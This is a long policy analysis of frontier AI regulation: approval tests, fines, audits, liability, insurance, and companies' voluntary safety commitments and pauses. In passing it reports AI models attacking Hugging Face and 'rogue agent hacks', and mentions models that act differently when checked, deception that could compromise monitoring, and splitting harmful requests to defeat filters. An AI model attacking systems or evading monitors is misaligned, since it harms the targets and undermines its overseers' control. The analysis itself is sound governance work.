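The assessment's main purpose is to control content. A standards committee issued technical requirements for it in February 2024. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It could refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so that developers could not pass by making it refuse everything.

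These requirements show that approval can work for a fast-moving technology when officials can define what they want to measure. But the approval can be narrow, since a model could pass by declining sensitive political questions and still help someone make a pathogen. The 2024 document told companies to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these risks. The Interim Measures also do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous internal test.

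Some Chinese experts want broader tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, had contributors from companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. It assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment. The report is advisory and does not represent the position of the Chinese government or any contributor.

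South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of very advanced systems but does not require approval before release. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The duties apply to systems that reach 10^26 computing operations and meet other criteria for how advanced they are and how much harm they could do. When the act took effect, the government said that no existing model met all the criteria.

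The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct them. Fines go up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. This grace period gives companies time to learn an unfamiliar law, which is sensible for a start-up with no compliance staff but less justified for a frontier developer that already tests for the same dangers under its own policy.

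### How much a breach can cost

Penalties differ enormously between these laws. The table compares the maximum fine for one breach under SB 53, the Korean act and the EU AI Act with the revenue that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported for 2025, which was about $403 billion.

| | South Korea | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for Alphabet | About $20,000 | $1 million | About $12 billion |
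| Share of annual revenue | 0.000005% | 0.00025% | 3% |
| Time Alphabet needs to take in that much | Less than 2 seconds | About 78 seconds | About 11 days |

If authorities detected one breach in ten, the expected penalty per breach would be $100,000 under SB 53 and $1.2 billion at the EU maximum. Alphabet might accept the SB 53 penalty to release a model a day earlier, but it would be unlikely to risk the EU one without a very good reason.

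However, the maximum is a poor guide to the fines the Commission will impose. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, fines can reach 6% of turnover. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and issued the first fine, of €120 million, two years later. A company that expects a similar outcome under the AI Act has much less to fear than the table suggests.

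Rapid growth weakens the EU penalty further, because the Commission calculates the limit from the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A full year at the third-quarter 2025 rate would bring in $5.6 billion, and 3% of that is $168 million. Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was higher than that. If the Commission waited until 2027, the limit would rise sharply, since 3% of revenue from the third quarter of 2026 alone is $510 million.

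Removing a model from the market takes effect immediately and can cost a company more than a fine. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days in June. At the company's third-quarter rate of sales, losing even a tenth of its revenue for 19 days would cost about $350 million, or 350 times the maximum fine under SB 53. The Commission can also order a withdrawal, but a company could challenge the order in the EU's courts, where officials would have to show that the risk justified it.

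## The case for audits, liability and insurance

A regulator that can order a model off the market still has to know when to do so, and the EU's AI Office has few staff for that work. Some researchers and legislators therefore want others to do more of the checking. Private auditors would examine developers, courts would make developers pay for the harm they cause, and insurers would charge careless developers more. The state would set the outcomes it wants and supervise those doing the checking.

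*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for auditors, who can study details that a company should never publish, such as how its filters fail, and tell the public only the conclusion. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from the proposal, but they are right that disclosure laws leave outsiders with documents they cannot check.

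### How an external audit works

Illinois passed the first American law that requires frontier developers to undergo audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

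Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and to release it only with working filters. An audit would go roughly as follows:

1. The auditor starts from a standard. In Illinois this is the act itself, which tells the company to follow its own framework. The auditor asks whether the company ran the biology tests and installed the filters it had promised.
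2. The company gives the auditor all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and copy nothing.
3. The auditor examines the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend repeating a sample of the company's tests, reading the release records and interviewing staff. A log showing that the biology test finished a week after the release would matter more than the score.
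4. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report also assesses the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor signs it.
5. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted report. It also sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.
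6. The developer pays. It may not make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

The weak point of audits is the standard they check against. A company could receive a good report for faithfully following a poor plan, as it could under the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues accept that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards to audit against.

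Audits also vary in how thoroughly the auditor looks. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, with very uncertain cost estimates.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for a few weeks and mostly accepts the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Spends months repeating tests, reading records and interviewing staff | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
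| 3 | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Uses several teams and hardware checks, on the assumption that the company may cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable straight away, and expected the second to follow within months.

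The largest developers can afford audits. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Qualified auditors are much harder to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI safety. Latham & Watkins add that traditional auditors may not understand frontier models, while AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit. The EU's code of practice requires outside evaluation only where a company can find qualified evaluators.

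### Auditing a model, a safeguard or a company

Auditors test what a model can do after the company removes its filters and refusal training. They measure, for example, how much the model helps with a plan to acquire a pathogen. A worrying result does not establish how dangerous the product is, because good filters may keep that help from users.

Auditing a safeguard means trying to defeat it. The auditor might split a dangerous request across several accounts so that each part looks harmless. The auditor also has to confirm that customers get the safeguard that was tested, since the company could loosen it or connect the model to a new tool a week later.

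An audit of a company's procedures covers who approves releases, whether managers rush the safety staff, and what models employees use internally. It may include the company's records of computing power, which can reveal a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one part of a company and mistakes it for a conclusion about the whole. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, an auditor could have correctly approved the filters in OpenAI's public products and still missed the danger in a test that ran without them. An auditor who inspected the test environment would have had a better chance of finding it.

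Developers have already given outsiders some non-public access and let them publish findings, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and its October 2026 review of OpenAI, but participation was voluntary.

### The comparison with financial auditing

Accountants routinely examine companies' confidential information, keep it secret, and publish a short opinion that investors rely on. Advocates of AI audits want a similar system, and they also draw lessons from the accounting profession's failures.

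Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects auditors' work and can punish them.

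Auditors still miss large frauds. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion in its accounts turned out not to exist, although the accounting firm EY had approved its financial statements for years.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar oversight board for AI. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. Conflicts of interest may be even harder to avoid in AI because there are so few clients. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each.

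Evidence from pollution auditing gives strong reason to doubt a system in which AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not isolate the effect of payment.

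The comparison with accounting is weakest where AI lacks agreed standards. Accountants have detailed rules and can ask a bank whether the money is there, but nobody has agreed how well a biosecurity filter must work. Unlike a bank balance, a model's behaviour can also change because someone is checking it. Developers change their products so often that last year's audit may describe a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues suggest certificates that lapse automatically after a material change, though auditors have not yet agreed what counts as material.

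### Verification bodies and regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a way to set standards without asking legislators to design the tests. A government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate at which a model gives useful help with biological weapons. It would license several private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways to achieve that outcome. Each developer would have to hire one, and a regulator that failed the government's tests could lose its licence.

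Competing private regulators could produce better tests than a single agency would, and they can pay higher salaries than most governments. But developers might prefer whichever regulator is easiest to satisfy. The threat of losing their licence is supposed to keep regulators from being lax, but it works best when failures are frequent and visible. If regulators are judged on whether they prevent catastrophes, a careless one could have the same perfect record as a careful one for years. Officials would then have to judge the quality of the regulators' tests, which requires much of the expertise that governments find hard to hire.

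The way the government pays private regulators also matters. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a market of private regulators in *Both eyes open* (2023) and found that rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe companies can backfire. Companies learn how hard the regulators are looking and adjust their behaviour, so regulators catch fewer of them and have less reason to invest in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money from any regulator that misses a danger it should have found.

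American states have begun with a voluntary version. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes licensed "independent verification organizations" that check AI systems against outcomes set by government. Companies that opt in would gain public trust and "legal clarity". Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, AI safety groups supported an earlier version of the bill and technology trade associations opposed it.

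The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for these organisations, but does not require any developer to use one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. In April, Virginia ordered a study of the same idea, as Fathom (2026) announced.

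The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 was more demanding. Under it, verification organisations licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have monitored frontier models continuously and reported breaches to the US attorney general and participating states. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, also calls for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

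California's rule on lawsuits is a reasonable compromise, but it may attract few volunteers. Although an audit can help a careful developer defend itself, it can also give a victim's lawyer a list of known faults, a risk that the law firm Cooley (2026) points out to its clients. Stronger legal protection would persuade more companies to take part, but Brundage and colleagues warn that granting it in return for a shallow audit would make things worse.

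### How liability would change a release decision

Someone injured by a product can usually sue for negligence, but they must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the product or activity caused the harm. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Brundage's co-authors, argued for extending it to advanced AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

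Strict liability appeals to people who doubt that legislators or judges can say which safeguards are reasonable. The developer decides how much to spend on safety and pays if it has spent too little.

Imagine that a developer has a model ready but its filters are weak. Fixing them would take three months and cost $200 million in lost sales. If the company releases the model now, there is a 1% chance that someone will use it to cause $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is therefore $500 million, and for simplicity the fix removes it completely. The public would be better off if the company waited. Whether the company waits depends on how much it expects to pay. (All the figures are invented.)

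| Situation | What the developer would pay after the harm | Expected cost of releasing now | Cheaper choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court assigns it all the harm, and it can pay | $50 billion | $500 million | Fix the filters |
| The court assigns it 30%, and the rest to the attacker and others | $15 billion | $150 million | Release now |
| The court assigns it all the harm, but it has only $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | Release now |

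Strict liability could raise the developer's share in the second case, since victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would not help in the third, because a company with $10 billion cannot pay more than that. Its expected cost is $100 million whether the harm would be $50 billion or $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger harm.

Liability also fails when harm is hard to trace to a model. If victims could connect an attack to the model in one out of five cases, even a developer able to pay all damages would expect to lose only $100 million, and would release the model. Tracing is difficult because an attacker might have consulted several chatbots and a textbook, or run a downloaded model that left no record with its developer.

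Weil proposes making companies pay for the catastrophes they risked as well as the harm they caused. If a model caused a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. The Hugging Face attack might be a candidate. Companies would face these damages while they can still pay them. However, a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, with no better evidence than legislators have now.

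Full liability can also be too strict. If a model helps scientists find a cure, most of the benefit goes to patients. A developer that pays for all the harm its models cause but receives only a small part of the benefit may hold back models that would do more good than harm.

### What insurers are doing

If a law required developers to carry large insurance policies, victims could collect damages even when a developer could not pay. The insurer would have its own money at stake and could demand an audit before covering a model, or offer a lower premium for better filters.

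Some insurers have started to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London backed a policy from Armilla, a start-up, that can pay out when a chatbot performs worse than expected. But many other insurers are moving towards excluding AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, the basic cover businesses buy against claims that they injured someone or damaged property. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI broad enough to include almost any system that learns from data and produces text, images or code.

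A lawyer who defends insurance disputes told Carrier Management (2026) that by July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies, such as cyber insurance, may still cover some AI losses. A business that builds on a rented model could therefore be insured against a data breach but not an injury.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI. They can insure thousands of shops against fire because the shops rarely all burn down at once, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. They also have little history for calculating premiums. Brundage and colleagues think audits could supply some of the missing information, and want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. Clear exclusions might lead businesses to demand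 audited models, since they would know they were carrying the risk themselves, but an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect it.

Frontier developers need far more insurance than insurers seem willing to sell. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. That amount would cover 0.6% of the $50 billion harm in the example.

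Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, operators of large reactors must buy private insurance and share any accident costs above that coverage, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. A shared fund for frontier AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. It would also need a limit, and the public would bear any losses above it.

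## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Audits, lawsuits and insurance put outside pressure on developers. The public needs less of that pressure if companies keep promises that nobody can enforce.

Supporters of voluntary commitments, including the Trump administration, rely on reputation and peer pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this can work in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. But Amodei also wants binding legislation, so he evidently doesn't think reputation alone is enough.

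Critics expect companies to back away from their promises when keeping them hurts the business. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that the race among AI companies leads anywhere safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic speeds up the whole industry by staying in front, and that the standard it sets for others is still "woefully inadequate".

The useful evidence in this disagreement comes from promises that require a company to spend money, take more time or reveal information it would otherwise keep secret. Both sides expect companies to keep easier promises, so those cannot settle the disagreement.

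### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 had done to keep their commitments.

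Researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report faults. They then looked for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest at 13% (four indicators). The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

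| What the companies promised | Average score | Example of what earned a point |
|---|---|---|
| Mark audio and images made by AI | 92% | A watermark, or having no audio or image models |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | A description of what the model can do |
| Study risks to society | 55% | A partnership to protect children |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Membership of a government-backed consortium |
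| Try to make models misbehave before release | 35% | Tests by outside experts |
| Apply AI to major social problems | 35% | Training for students and workers |
| Encourage outsiders to report faults | 34% | A reward scheme that covers AI systems |
| Protect model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned | 17% | Limits on which staff can reach the files |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. (The paper also gives an average of 23% for this commitment. The difference comes from Palantir, which is one of the 11 zeros in the summary but has full marks in the detailed scores.)

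A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, so the low score for model weights is hard to interpret. The 34% score for encouraging outside reports is more worrying. A reward scheme works only if people know about it, so few of the eight companies that scored zero are likely to have had a good one.

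High scores can also be misleading. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they received their watermarking points without doing anything. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge. All 16 described their models' capabilities, for example, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The difference might be due to peer pressure within the forum, or to its members being large AI developers with more safety work to publish.

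The pledge's wording also made it hard to break. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could argue that the pledge did not apply to it. Other parts, such as a promise to empower safety teams, were too vague to test. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies report publicly on what they have done.

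### The Seoul commitments

The promises companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen developers signed at first, and four more joined later. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025.

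Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul. Nine other signatories had published one by around the deadline: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Several of these, including Amazon's, Meta's and Microsoft's, appeared within days of the Paris summit. The timing is fairly good evidence that the pledge and the prospect of public embarrassment in Paris made companies act. However, xAI published only a draft, and took six months to release an updated version it had promised within three.

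The other eight signatories had still published nothing by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They were all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The number of companies with such frameworks does not seem to have grown much since. Williams and Freund counted 12 in March 2026, including Anthropic, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

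Sixty percent of the signatories kept their promise to write and publish a framework. They included most of the leading American developers, which matters more for the risk than the percentage does. But publishing a framework is much easier than following one when it requires a company to stop.

### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

A company that writes its own promise can change it before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case because Anthropic publishes every version with a list of changes.

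The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless and malicious rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the second version, from October 2024, greatly widened this exception by letting the company lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

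Even so, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This version took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed those safeguards so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic argued that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around the filters than from theft by an employee. This is plausible, but the timing will make it hard to persuade outsiders that convenience played no part.

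The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version as of early December, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

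Three clauses now tie Anthropic's conduct to that of its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay as long as necessary to show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them and delay until it can.
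- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two clauses apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

Williams and Freund explain that under its old policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but could lower them if others did not follow. Under these clauses, it starts lower and promises to do more if others do. This can leave careful companies stuck, because two companies that would each strengthen security after seeing good evidence that the other had done so may each wait for the other. The second clause also depends on evidence about rivals' safeguards that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

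Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons besides its fear of being overtaken by less careful rivals when it announced the rewrite. Its tests could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so the company had a weak case for asking others to act. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for its future models. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive made the competitive argument more bluntly, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

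Many critics consider the rewrite a broken promise, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had said so. He conceded that it had been "easy to get the impression" of a binding promise. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the post answered that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky is right about the text, but people act on what they believe was promised. Someone who joined Anthropic or stopped objecting to it because of the pause commitment relied on a weaker commitment than they had thought.

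Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit that it will not pause alone than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also value the new risk reports, which explain why the company goes ahead with a model. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the additional reporting.

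OpenAI loosened its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The new version allows OpenAI to release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on LessWrong, criticized the new version for leaving unclear how much assurance would be enough.

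The new framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 framework that its use of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them.

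The three developers with the oldest frameworks all have clauses that let them take competitors' actions into account. This supports the critics' prediction about costly promises, although none of the three has publicly invoked such a clause to release a model with weaker safeguards.

### When developers have held back

In the summer of 2026 developers had to decide whether to slow down, with models that were more dangerous than any before.

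On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on its next model, Astra, and slowing its development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Astra performed so strongly in early tests of its hacking skills that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", in a statement quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with Critical capabilities needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI therefore tested Astra in isolated environments and monitored it for risky actions during training.

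Astra is the best evidence for the supporters' view, because OpenAI's own rule applied to a valuable model and the company slowed down before it was certain of the danger. The monitoring would also add a large computing burden, equal to roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, according to TechSpot.

Other pauses came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the company also put off its largest planned training run. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*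 (2026).

Peer pressure probably contributed. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop a way to slow frontier AI if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. But the companies were also under political pressure. Members of Congress had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, and TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI. A company that slows down to avoid a law is responding partly to the state, so the summer's pauses are weaker evidence of what reputation could achieve where no law was likely.

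Anthropic's latest delay is less clearly a response to a scandal. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes a six-week delay to the release, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision, and that the company might extend the delay in January.

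Anthropic had just gone public, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement. That is encouraging for anyone who thinks a company can benefit from a reputation for caution, though investors may have judged that six weeks would cost little.

In the same announcement, Amodei calls on lawmakers to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own trial will last 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes for everyone, which gives a rough measure of how far a company will go alone.

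Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Outsiders could not easily check the pauses. OpenAI did not say when its slowdown had begun or would end, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In August it had also said it was rewriting its framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone judging whether OpenAI keeps its promises therefore needs to note which version was in force at the time.

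Companies have a better record with modest goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. It reports meeting the goal on 6 October 2026. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough for an auditor to check.

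### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Older industries have tried self-regulation long enough for researchers to measure the results. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Four years later the main American chemical trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. For many years the association did not require outside inspections or expel members that ignored the codes.

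Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996 and compared each facility's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the improvements to other members.

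Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They adjusted for the possibility that dirtier companies were more likely to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme.

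However, a companion study from the same year, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents by about two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If the same is true in AI, developers will be more reliable at preventing theft of their models, which are worth billions to them, than at preventing harm to people who are not their customers.

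Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO's teams, which included staff from other operators, inspected each plant for about two weeks, usually every year or two. INPO graded each plant from 1 to 5 and announced the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives. A bad grade could raise a plant's insurance premium.

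*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, studies INPO through interviews and documents. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. By the industry's own figures, a typical plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and none three decades later. This evidence is weaker than that from the chemical studies because every operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the government tightened its own rules over the same period.

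INPO also needed the government's help. For years it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant's managers did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the chief executive soon left.

The table compares both programmes with frontier AI.

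| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Mostly the members themselves | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | Mostly the developers; six have agreed to hire auditors |
| What a careless member risks | Very little | A bad grade in front of its peers and a higher premium | Bad publicity |
| Which authority stands behind the programme | None that enforced the codes | A regulator that could shut a plant | The EU's AI Office; in the United States, improvised measures such as export controls |
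| Whether members compete for customers | Yes | Rarely, because most had regional monopolies | Yes, intensely |

INPO had independent inspections, consequences for poor performance and the backing of a strong regulator, while Responsible Care had none of these. The comparison cannot show which mattered most, but the Peach Bottom case suggests that peer pressure alone was not enough, even under unusually good conditions.

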